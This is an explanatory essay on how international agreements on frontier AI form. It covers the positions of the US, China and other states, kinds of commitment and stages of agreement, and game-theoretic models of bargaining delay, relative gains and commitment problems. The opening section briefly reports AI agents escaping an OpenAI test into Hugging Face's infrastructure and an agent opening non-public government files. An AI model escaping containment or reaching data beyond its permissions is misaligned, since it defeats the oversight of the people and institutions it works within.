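# Which international agreements on frontier AI come first, and how disputes over the gains affect them

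## What counts as an agreement on frontier AI, and when it is reached

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program that does one job, such as reading X-rays, a frontier system can write software, summarise a contract and search a computer network for security holes. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, names Google and OpenAI among the builders of the models, Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as makers of the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers of the computing infrastructure.

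Accidents with these systems already cross company and national boundaries. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and reached Hugging Face's infrastructure, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes both cases.

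Governments have begun to make agreements about the dangers of frontier AI. The usual impression is that promises to warn each other come early and promises to share the gains come late. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as an agreement, when it counts as reached, and who takes part in the negotiations.

### The parties and their aims

The United States wants to stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China, said on 10 November 2026 that the two countries would keep competing for supremacy while working to reduce shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, he called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should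 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. At home, the administration has mostly preferred to leave the industry alone.

China wants to catch up, and its officials tend to see proposals for limits as proposals to hold China back. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended talks on AI between the two governments in Switzerland in 2024. They said the Americans came to discuss runaway systems, but the Chinese side quickly turned to export controls. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers slow down together. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair, according to WBJB's *Trump rolls out the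 red carpet for Xi as high-stakes summit begins* (2026). Beijing also wants AI in 90% of the country's key industrial sectors by 2030. Its leaders still care about accidents, and in November President Xi Jinping asked for joint work against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Other rich states have few frontier companies of their own. They want both a say over the rules and secure access to the technology, but these aims conflict. Chatham House describes the European Union as retreating from strict regulation for fear of lost growth and American retaliation, and Britain as courting American investment. But in September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, and on 1 December EU ministers called for one too. Germany's digital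 minister also said that Europe needs to catch up with the leading developers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports the ministers' remarks, citing Politico.

Developing states mostly depend on technology from the United States or China. According to Chatham House, many of them put access to infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. Some have asked for both access and rules. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

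Companies hold most of the information, and regulators largely rely on what developers choose to report or the access they choose to give. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), even in the United States the main government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI under voluntary arrangements and has no power over their release. Companies have commercial reasons to resist costly disclosure, but not all their staff share this reluctance. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, arguing that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

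### Five kinds of commitment

The commitments differ in what a government has to do, or give up, to keep them. The examples here are invented.

- Incident notification is a commitment to tell other governments about a serious AI accident, escape or attack. Two countries might agree that if an agent from a laboratory in one of them breaks into a hospital network in the other, the laboratory's government will telephone the hospital's government within six hours.
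- Misuse controls are measures to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Ten countries might require AI companies to check the identity of every customer who wants a model with advanced hacking skills.
- A pledge of human control is a promise that a person will take certain decisions. Two nuclear powers might declare that no AI system will ever have the authority to order a missile launch.
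- Risk sharing means rules on who accepts limits on AI development and who pays for harm that crosses borders. Three countries might cap the computing power that their companies use to train a single model, and agree that if a company's model blacks out a neighbour's power grid, the company's home country pays for the repairs.
- Benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of money, access, computing power or skills so that other countries gain from AI. A rich country might reserve a twentieth of a national data centre, free of charge, for universities in poorer ones. The word "deliberate" matters, since a company that sells a cheap AI service abroad may do a lot of good there without any government having committed itself to anything.

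A single document often contains several of these. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It covers incident reporting, misuse, model shutdown and cross-border harm, but some of its commitments are much firmer than others. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models within their control. Policy makers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage abroad. On incidents, the signatories commit to information sharing in general, but in the detail they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Each commitment needs its own record, because counting the declaration as a single agreement would hide these differences.

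### Declarations, pledges, channels, treaties and promises

The same commitment can also take several forms. One is a joint declaration, in which governments, sometimes with companies, state shared aims without creating a legal duty. The *Call for Control* is an example. It binds nobody, creates no agency and does not set the technical thresholds at which governments would intervene (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

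A political pledge is narrower. Leaders promise to act in a particular way and stake their reputations on it. For example, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. If the parties don't publish a common text, outsiders know only what each side chooses to say about the pledge.

A communication channel is a standing arrangement through which governments can reach each other, with named offices, a secure line and staff on duty at all hours. It is distinct from incident notification, though the two are easily confused, because having a channel does not oblige a government to use it. Any such duty comes from a separate rule about what each side must report.

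A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, often only after national parliaments approve it. Asia Society expects the current US-China talks to produce a looser set of arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. A company's voluntary promise binds no state, but it is relevant here because governments can often act on frontier AI only through the companies. The White House accord on AI is the main American example. Its signatories, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised internal safety controls and outside auditors.

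An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to how much it requires of states. Treaty scholars use the word "depth" for how much an agreement changes states' behavior compared with what they would have done without it. An informal pledge can be deeper than a formal treaty whose members only promise what they were already doing.

### Announced, specified, operating, verified

An agreement is reached in four stages. It is *announced* when the parties say publicly that they agree. It is *specified* when they have settled who must do what, by when, and in response to which events. It is *operating* when the staff, money or equipment are in place and in use. It is *verified* when someone other than the party that made the commitment can check whether that party keeps it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar sequence,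 from voluntary transparency through structured commitments to verified limits. That sequence covers the whole relationship between the United States and China, whereas the four stages here apply to each commitment separately.

By early December 2026, the White House accord had moved from announced towards specified, because officials and companies set dates for it on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines of 31 December for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board carry out a review by 31 January. The auditors may later bring the accord close to verified, though each company hires its own.

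Which agreement came first can depend on which stage is counted. Suppose that two rival states, Arland and Besk, announce a hotline for AI accidents in March. In June they announce a fund to buy computing time for universities in poorer countries, and publish the sum and the list of recipients the same day. The fund makes its first payment in October, and an outside auditor checks its accounts the following April. The hotline takes longer because officials spend eleven months arguing over what counts as a serious accident.

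| Stage | Hotline | Computing fund | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March, year 1 | June, year 1 | Hotline |
| Specified | February, year 2 | June, year 1 | Fund |
| Operating | September, year 2 | October, year 1 | Fund |
| Verified | Not reached | April, year 2 | Fund |

Historians studying the same two states over the same eighteen months will write that safety came before sharing if they go by announcements, and that sharing came first if they go by working arrangements.

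The dates in this example are contrived, and a fund could also sit empty for a decade after it is announced. But the hotline's problems are realistic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold for telling the other country. They would probably also need technical staff. Verification is even harder. There is a receipt when a fund pays a university, but when a hotline stays silent, the other country can't tell whether nothing has happened or somebody has decided not to call.

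The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 began at the lowest level of agreement. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Asia Society suggests that such arrangements stay at this level because, in both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models often lack authority, and the people with authority lack the expertise. An endorsement by two presidents therefore gives "a channel rather than a process". Even commitments that are carried out can lapse, as the Geneva talks of 2024 did when the American administration changed.

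### Two rivals, a club, or everyone

The order also depends on the forum, because each forum has different members and the members want different things.

An agreement between the United States and China needs only two signatures and covers most of the world's frontier AI. Neither country has an obvious reason to subsidise the other, so benefit sharing in the sense defined above hardly arises between them, although they constantly quarrel over chips. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge came before any incident channel between the two countries, and in June 2026 Asia Society still counted it as their only concrete understanding on AI.

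A club of like-minded states can agree on more detail because its members trust each other more and compete less, but its weakness is that important states can stay outside. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, but the United States and China did not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, which gives the club some reach into American laboratories without the American government. The *Call for Control* drew a wider group, again without the United States or China. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts leaders or ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. Incident reporting, misuse and cross-border harm all entered the Paris Declaration on the same day, so only the later stages can show which came first.

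Most UN members build no frontier AI, so in negotiations among all of them, access to its benefits is likely to be on the agenda from the start, next to safety or ahead of it. The drawback of including everyone is the UN's habit of deciding by consensus, which Chatham House warns can reduce a text to the lowest common denominator. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. According to Biometric Update, the unsettled questions include who will have the power to enforce any rules and which countries will have a say in setting them.

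Whom a bilateral deal covers has practical consequences for countries outside it. Arland and Besk may have a hotline that is specified, staffed and tested every week, but nobody has promised to call a third country if a system from Arland shuts down that country's hospitals.

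## How disputes over terms delay agreement

In the invented case of Arland and Besk, officials spent eleven months arguing over what counts as a serious accident, although both governments wanted the hotline. Perhaps Arland has more AI companies and wanted a high threshold so that it would seldom have to report an accident, while Besk wanted to hear about every one. This is a distributive dispute, meaning a disagreement over which of several deals to adopt when every party prefers any of them to no deal. Such a dispute can delay an agreement that nobody opposes, and political scientists have identified some of the factors that affect how long the delay lasts.

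### Coordination, distribution and enforcement

Sometimes the parties have no reason to dispute the terms. Suppose Arland and Besk need a common form for reporting AI accidents, and neither cares which one they choose, as long as both use it. In each cell of this table and the next two, the first number is what Arland gets and the second is what Besk gets.

| | Besk uses form A | Besk uses form B |
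|---|---|---|
| Arland uses form A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Arland uses form B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is simple coordination. A short meeting settles it, and afterwards neither state has any reason to change forms.

Suppose two governments need a common safety test for AI models. Companies in each country have built their products around that country's test, so each government wants the other to switch.

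| | Besk adopts Arland's test | Besk adopts Besk's test |
|---|---|---|
| Arland adopts Arland's test | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Arland adopts Besk's test | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both states are better off sharing either test than using two different ones, and once they share one, neither gains by going back. But they may be slow to agree, because each would rather wait for the other to switch. In the textbook version of this game, *Battle of the Sexes*, a husband prefers a boxing match and his wife prefers the opera, but both would rather go together than apart.

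An enforcement problem is the difficulty of getting parties to keep a deal that each could profit from breaking. Suppose Arland and Besk have agreed to cap the computing power their companies use to train a model.

| | Besk keeps the cap | Besk cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Arland keeps the cap | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Arland cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Arland and Besk each get more by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get nothing, although both would have been better off keeping the cap. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The two states can escape it if they expect to deal with each other for years. Each then keeps the cap as long as the other does, and the prospect of losing the arrangement can outweigh a quick gain from cheating if cheating is discovered soon enough.

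In the 1980s, research on international cooperation concentrated on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the parties are trapped in an outcome they all want to leave. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that in broadcasting, telecommunications, radio frequencies and satellite observation of the earth, governments had instead disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no party can gain unless another loses. The more powerful states tended to get their way. Where power was lopsided and governments disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, they created no common rules. They did create rules for the radio spectrum, because no state could settle its allocation alone.

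Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the Forms of International Cooperation*, noted that states choosing how to cooperate often don't know which option is best, and each holds part of the evidence. They would benefit from pooling it, but a state that prefers its own option has a reason to slant what it reports. If Arland's laboratories found that Besk's safety test catches more dangerous behaviour, for example, admitting this would weaken Arland's case. Morrow concluded that an arrangement can resolve the dispute over terms or get states to share what they know, but not both. If one state leads and the other follows, for instance, the dispute ends, but the follower withholds its information because the leader could use it to exploit the follower. In a later model, from *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states also misrepresent their preferences to move a common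 policy closer to the one they favour. They hand the decision to an international organisation only if their interests are already close and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that most international issues involve problems of both coordination and enforcement. There is nearly always more than one way to write a treaty, so states must first agree on a version, and most versions then give some state a reason to cheat. Fearon therefore thought it a mistake to debate which problem was more common, or to class strategic arms talks as a prisoner's dilemma and air-traffic conventions as coordination, as earlier writers had. A cap on computing power involves both problems. Two hypothetical states, Arland and Besk, would have to agree on whose companies get the higher cap, and either could then break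 the agreement.

### Holding out for the better deal

Fearon put the two problems into one model, with a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase. Arland is state 1 and Besk is state 2. A deal produces a total gain of 1 a year, and the two states disagree over how to share it. The values in the right-hand column are illustrative and do not come from Fearon.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
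|---|---|---|
| z | Arland's yearly gain under whichever deal they adopt; Besk gets 1 − z | Depends on the deal |
| x, y | The two possible deals, measured by Arland's gain; Arland prefers x, Besk prefers y, and x is larger than y | 0.9 and 0.1 (wide pair), or 0.55 and 0.45 (narrow pair) |
| c1, c2 | The cost of no agreement to Arland and to Besk, per year | 0.1 each |
| r | The discount rate: how quickly a payoff loses value the further off it is | 0.05 a year |
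| a | What a state gains per year by cheating while the other complies; always more than 1 | 1.5 |
| b | What a state loses per year by complying while the other cheats | Drops out of the results |
| Δ | The detection lag: how long the other state takes to notice cheating and respond | Worked out below |

The bargaining phase is a war of attrition. Arland and Besk each decide how long to hold out, and the first to give in accepts the deal the other prefers. Until then, the lack of an agreement harms both.

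In the wide pair, Arland gets 0.1 a year from now on if it concedes today. If it holds out, it forgoes that 0.1 and loses another 0.1 because there is no agreement, so it is 0.2 a year worse off while it waits. If Besk concedes, Arland gets 0.9 a year instead of 0.1. An extra 0.8 a year for ever, discounted at 5%, is worth 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 today. The expected gain from waiting therefore equals the loss if Besk's chance of conceding is 0.2 / 16, or 1.25% a year. If the chance were higher, Arland would always wait, and if it were lower, Arland would concede at once. A prolonged standoff can last only if each state's chance of conceding keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Besk faces the same sums, so it must also expect a 1.25% chance each year that Arland will concede. The chance that one of them concedes is then 2.5% a year, and the average wait is 1 / 0.025 = 40 years.

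In symbols, waiting costs Arland y + c1 a year and Besk 1 − x + c2, and the prize is worth (x − y) / r to either of them. Adding up the odds and inverting them gives Fearon's expression for the expected delay:

expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

| Deals | Gap (x − y) | Cost of no agreement, each | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 years |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 40 years |
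| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 13 years |

With the narrow pair of deals, the gain from getting the better deal instead of the worse one falls from 16 to 2, and each side loses more by waiting because even the worse deal is worth having. With the wide pair and greater losses from having no agreement, that gain stays at 16, but each side loses a lot by waiting.

The 40 years is an average, and actual delays vary widely. With a 2.5% chance of agreement each year, Arland and Besk have a 22% chance of agreeing within ten years, and some pairs of states in their position would take a century. The formula also applies only if they do not settle immediately. The model has other solutions in which one side expects to lose and gives in at the start, and Fearon says that delay should appear in only some cases. In his own example, states lose much more by waiting. If no agreement is worth −5 to each state,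 the deals are worth 1 and 0, and the discount rate is 10%, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time.

### Keeping the deal afterwards

Once they have a deal, Arland and Besk are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon assumes that each cooperates until it catches the other cheating and then never cooperates again. He chose this harsh rule to simplify the algebra, and says that none of his substantive results depend on it.

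If Arland complies for ever, it gets z a year, which is worth z / r today. If it cheats, it gets a per year until Besk notices and responds, and from then on it pays c1 a year for ever. Comparing the two totals, Arland complies as long as r × Δ is no more than ln[(a + c1) / (a − z)], where ln is the natural logarithm. Besk's limit has the same form, with its own cost and its own share of the gain. A deal lasts only if both states comply, so the condition is

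r × Δ ≤ the smaller of ln[(a + c1) / (a − z)] and ln[(a + c2) / (a − 1 + z)]

The state that gets less from the deal normally determines how long detection can take before the deal fails. If the wide pair ends in z = 0.1, that state is Arland. Its limit is ln(1.6 / 1.4) = 0.134, which divided by 0.05 gives a detection lag of about 2.7 years. If Besk would need longer than that to catch it, Arland cheats. Besk, with 0.9 a year, would stay honest even if detection took almost 20 years. In the narrow pair, the worse-off state gets 0.45, and the deal holds with a lag of up to about 8.4 years. States choosing between lopsided deals therefore take longer to agree, and they also need better monitoring once they have.

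The cost of no agreement affects which deals can last. If Besk's cost rises to 0.5, Arland's stays at 0.1 and detection takes four years, Arland would break the deal that gives it 0.1, because its limit is still 2.7 years. Besk would keep an equally bad deal, because returning to no agreement would hurt it more than Arland, and its limit is 7.1 years. Only the deal that favours Arland can last, so Besk gains nothing by holding out and concedes at once. Fearon calls the state with the lower cost of no agreement the more powerful one, and in this case the difference in power settles the terms before bargaining starts.

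When violations would take so long to detect that no deal would last, officials have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, make vague commitments that serve some other political purpose, or not hold talks at all. This makes it hard to attribute the slow progress of AI agreements to disputes over gains, because slow detection could produce the same vague commitments. The signatories of the *Call for Control* may have left out technical thresholds because they could not agree on any, or because they saw no point in negotiating one that nobody could check. Employees of frontier companies have called for tools to pace AI development, and these would have to come before serious bargaining over limits.

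### Why large gains need not mean long delays

In Fearon's model, higher stakes alone don't make governments bargain harder over AI. Making every payoff a thousand times larger increases the gain from holding out and the loss from delay by the same factor, so the wide pair still takes 40 years on average to agree and the narrow pair 1.8.

The expected delay depends on how large the gap between the rival deals is compared with the value of reaching one. Suppose the total gain rises from 1 to 10 a year but Arland and Besk still disagree over only 0.8 a year. Each then loses a lot by waiting, and the expected delay falls from 40 years to 1.7. But if the gap also grows tenfold, while the loss from having no agreement stays at 0.1, the delay rises to about 73 years. So the large benefits of AI do not by themselves explain why agreements to share them should come late. Disputes over terms explain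 it only if the rival versions of a benefit-sharing deal are far apart compared with what each government would gain from having any version, and the rival versions of an incident-notification deal are not.

When states care more about the future, agreements are easier to enforce but can take longer to reach. Earlier writers on cooperation held that a long "shadow of the future" makes agreement easier, because states that value future dealings have more to lose by cheating. Fearon accepts this for enforcement, but a patient state also has more to gain by holding out for better terms, and loses less by signing next year instead of this year. In the wide pair, both effects are exactly proportional.

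| Discount rate (r) | Expected delay | Longest detection lag the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.05 | 40 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.10 | 20 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.50 | 4 years | About 3 months |

The discount rate r includes both impatience and the chance that events, such as a change of government or of technology, make a deal worthless, so a rate of 0.5 is less extreme than it sounds. Officials who expect new kinds of AI system to make a technical rule obsolete within a couple of years have little reason to spend five years fighting over it. They also have little reason to obey it if cheating would go unnoticed for six months. Governments have more reason to fight over the founding rules of a permanent AI body, because they expect to live with those rules for decades. Fearon makes the same point about long-lasting regimes in general.

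He sees this pattern in a rough comparison of cases. Governments often agree quickly to intervene together in currency markets, a task that is soon over. But Russia and Japan have gone decades without settling their dispute over the Kuril Islands, though both lose trade and investment as a result, and any settlement would be expected to last indefinitely. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the idea on a random sample of agreements across different issue areas. Agreements without an expiry provision took twice as long to negotiate as those with one and other short-term agreements. Expiry provisions may not fully explain the difference, since negotiators may put them in agreements on matters that were easier to begin with. But the result supports the model where it differs most from earlier theory, and it suggests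 that negotiators who want an AI agreement soon can give it an end date, though they would have to bargain again.

### Waiting games in trade and nuclear arms

Fearon's more detailed evidence comes from trade and the Cold War. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, governments made the decisive concessions only just before the American president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. Until then, each side had reason to hope that the other would offer more. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators let three such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Worries about cheating played little part. Fearon argues that governments bargained so hard because they expected to keep to whatever they signed.

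This kind of evidence is biased, as he points out. In most negotiations that last long enough for scholars to study, governments already thought they could enforce a deal. Where they thought they couldn't, they may never have started talks, or may have settled for a shallower deal. Trade talks therefore don't show that cheating seldom matters.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better test because we can follow it over time, including the years without serious talks. In the 1950s the Soviets refused inspections, fearing that the Americans would use them for spying. The Americans argued that no arms agreement could be enforced without inspections. Serious bargaining began on matters that each side could check from a distance. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere needed no inspectors because either side could detect the other's tests and resume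 its own. Later in the 1960s, reconnaissance satellites made it possible to negotiate over missiles. By then the main arguments were about how many missiles to allow and which ones counted.

Monitoring was only part of the trouble in arms talks even in the 1950s, according to Fearon. In a memo of June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater military potential therefore gave it a bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but meant to endure it rather than give up that advantage. Matthew Evangelista, the historian on whom Fearon relies for his account of the talks, concludes instead that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If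 he is right, this was not a distributive dispute in the sense used here, which requires each side to prefer every available deal to none. A single memo cannot settle the disagreement, and the American military chiefs may not have shared Dulles's view of the costs.

The same doubt applies to AI. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown as unfair. The objection could have been to the terms or to any slowdown at all, since a government waiting for a better offer looks much like one that wants no deal.

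### Where frontier AI departs from the model

Fearon regards the limit of two possible deals as probably his most restrictive assumption. If Arland and Besk could settle on 0.5 each, the contest might never begin. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's classic 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers. If they are well informed and can divide the prize as they like, they agree immediately, however patient they are. Fearon defends his assumption by arguing that governments often behave as if they had few options, because a leader must win over ministries and interest groups at home before changing an offer.

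Some issues are hard to settle by compromise. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, describes cases in which a state that gets half of what it wants gains much less than half the value. In his example, winning everything is worth 1 to either party, and an equal split is worth only a quarter to each. Both would rather toss a coin for everything, which is worth a half on average, if they could trust each other to accept the result. Technical standards often have this problem, because each state prefers the standard its firms already use, and a blend of the two may work worse than either. A common AI safety test could easily have the same problem.

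Money and computing time, however, are easy to divide. If a rich state offers foreign universities 2% of a data centre and their governments ask for 10%, they can agree on any share in between. The two-deal assumption therefore fits a dispute over AI standards better than one over a benefit-sharing fund, which makes the model less useful for explaining why benefit sharing is slow. Governments can also widen the range of possible deals by adding another issue to the bargain.

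Even when states can divide the gains, they may delay agreement if each is unsure how long the other can hold out. A state may refuse a reasonable offer to show that it can wait. In Fearon's version of the war of attrition, each state knows its own cost of no agreement but only the range of the other's. A state's preferred deal is worth 1 to it and the other deal 0, and each state's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2. A state with cost c plans to hold out for (1 / r) × ln[c / (2(c − 1))] years, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 0.05, a state with a cost of 2 gives in at once, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 8 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 34.

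This version is more realistic in that, with private information, the state that loses less by waiting holds out longer. With full information, raising what Besk loses without an agreement in the wide pair from 0.1 to 0.5 makes *Arland* concede three times as often, because Arland's odds of conceding have to rise to keep Besk indifferent between conceding and waiting. Fearon gives the average time to agreement with private information as about 1 / r, or roughly 20 years at the same discount rate. That appears to be the average time at which the more stubborn state would have quit. The contest ends when the first state quits, which on his assumptions takes (1 − ln 2) / r on average, or about 6 years. This correction does not change his main result, because the delay still doubles when the discount rate halves.

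Neither version fits frontier AI well. Fearon's private-information model assumes that a government knows how much another year without an agreement would harm it. Governments that depend on what developers choose to report may not know this. They could hold out because they underestimate a danger, then concede suddenly after an accident.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but one American department was tightening China's access to chips while another handled the AI talks. Within a country, a company might lose sales because of an agreement, while a hospital elsewhere bears the risk of having none, so no single figure for what the country loses without an agreement describes them both. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models leaders who may have to renegotiate and may lose office. The prospect of a successor changes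 what a leader will accept today, and a foreign government can shape its offer to influence the election. The Geneva talks on AI lapsed when the American administration changed, so neither government can assume that its present counterpart will still be in office to keep a deal.

The assumption of constant costs fits AI worst. In the wide pair, raising the cost of no agreement from 0.1 to 0.5 for both states cuts the delay from 40 years to 13, and a serious accident could cause a rise like that within days. The two states' costs may also diverge. If Besk expects its companies to catch up with Arland's in three years, it has a reason to put off any agreement that would fix today's positions, while Arland has a reason to hurry. Dulles made a similar calculation, but he expected time to favour the side that was already ahead. In Tingley's laboratory experiments, participants repeatedly divided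 a resource as their bargaining strength changed, and they reached more wasteful outcomes when they were more likely to go on playing. The participants were not governments, but the result suggests that patience does more harm when the balance of strength is shifting. A deal may itself shift that balance, and Fearon treats the fear of such relative gains as a separate problem from bargaining over terms.

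Finally, the model has only two states. With more, a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it, and this risk works like a higher discount rate. During the negotiations over the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of a separate arrangement between themselves when talks with Britain stalled. The nine governments behind the Paris Declaration could have made the same threat to a hesitant tenth. The United States and China cannot make it to each other in their bilateral talks, because if either walks out, the other has no one left to sign with.

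## When a share of the gains is also a share of power

So far, Arland and Besk have each cared only about their own gain. Rival governments may also care about relative gains, meaning how much each gains from a deal compared with the other. If an AI deal makes Arland a little richer and Besk much richer, Besk could spend the difference on its armed forces, and Arland might have been safer without the deal.

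### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that the fear of a partner gaining more blocks cooperation that would make every party richer. No world government protects states from each other, so a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy in ten years. Suppose a deal creates 16 units of value for Arland and Besk to divide, and each state subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own. If Arland gets x units, it values the deal at x − k(16 − x), so it needs at least 16k / (1 + k) units to avoid counting the deal as a loss.

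| k | Least that each state must get | Divisions that both can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | Between 5.3 and 10.7 for Arland |
| 0.8 | 7.1 | Between 7.1 and 8.9 for Arland |
| 1 or more | 8 or more | None that leaves both better off |

The values that the two states put on a deal add up to 16 × (1 − k), so once k reaches 1 they have nothing to share. When k is below 1, small differences in the terms become serious. With k at 0.8, a split of 8.8 to 7.2 is worth about 3 to the state with the larger share and less than 0.2 to the other. The state with the smaller share would therefore lose little by holding out, as Fearon's 1998 model describes.

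Grieco's own formula is milder. It subtracts k times the gap between the two states' gains. An equal split has no gap, so both states would accept it however large k was. Under this formula, concern about relative gains prevents a deal only if the parties can't divide the gains evenly enough or can't tell in advance who will gain more. AI deals may often have both problems.

Robert Powell replied in 1991 that a state need not mind its rival's gain in itself, but has reason to mind if the rival can later use that gain against it, especially when using force would do the rival so little harm that it is tempted to attack. If war would be ruinous for both, the two states can cooperate even if one gains more. In the example, k depends on the subject of the deal. It might be close to zero for a hotline, since Besk can't use a warning about an accident to attack anyone, and close to 1 for technology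 with military uses. This would help explain why governments agree on incident notification before they agree to share the gains from AI. But the explanation is circular if we judge k by which deals fail. We need separate evidence, such as whether the armed forces want what the deal covers.

Also in 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains become less of an obstacle as the number of states grows. Suppose Arland has four equal rivals, including Besk, and compares its gain with their average. If it splits the 16 units equally with Besk, Arland gets 8 and its four rivals gain 2 on average. Even with k at 1, Arland now values the deal at 6. Each of the three states left out is 4 worse off by the same measure, which gives it a reason to look for a deal of its own. Snidal's argument applies least well to the United States and China, because no third country comes close to either of them in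 frontier AI. It applies better to a club such as the signatories of the Paris Declaration.

### Promises that a leader can outgrow

Suppose Arland leads in AI and asks Besk to close its frontier laboratories in return for a tenth of Arland's AI profits over the next thirty years. Besk might benefit from this deal. But if AI makes Arland so strong that Besk can't hurt it, Arland can stop paying in year five. Besk foresees this and keeps its laboratories open. Arland's leaders may sincerely intend to pay, but they can't bind their successors.

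This is a commitment problem. When Arland and Besk capped their companies' computing power, each had a reason to comply because the other could retaliate. Here, retaliation stops working once one side is strong enough. Fearon described this problem in 1995 as a cause of war. A declining state may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, because its rising rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later.

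According to Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, no bargain can work if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total the parties can divide minus what each could secure alone. Suppose AI will produce benefits worth 100 if Arland and Besk cooperate. Without a deal, Besk could secure 40 today and Arland 35, and their conflict would destroy the other 25, which is the surplus.

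By next year, Arland's AI will raise what it can take on its own from 35 to 75, a shift of 40. Arland will then accept nothing less than 75, so Besk can count on at most 25 from a deal today. Besk does better by acting now and securing its 40, which leaves Arland with 35 when it could have had 60. If AI raised Arland's position only from 35 to 55, a shift of 20, Besk could count on up to 45 and a deal would be possible. In Powell's model the power can be economic or political, so Besk might cut off Arland's supply of minerals or invest heavily in its own laboratories rather than go to war.

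The parties in this example know everything about each other and still fail to agree. Powell thinks commitment problems like this one explain long conflicts better than private information does, because after years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength well. He calls the preference for this explanation a research "bet", not a proven result. In 2006 he also argued that disputes over prizes that can't be divided, such as the one in Urpelainen's coin-toss example, are fundamentally commitment problems.

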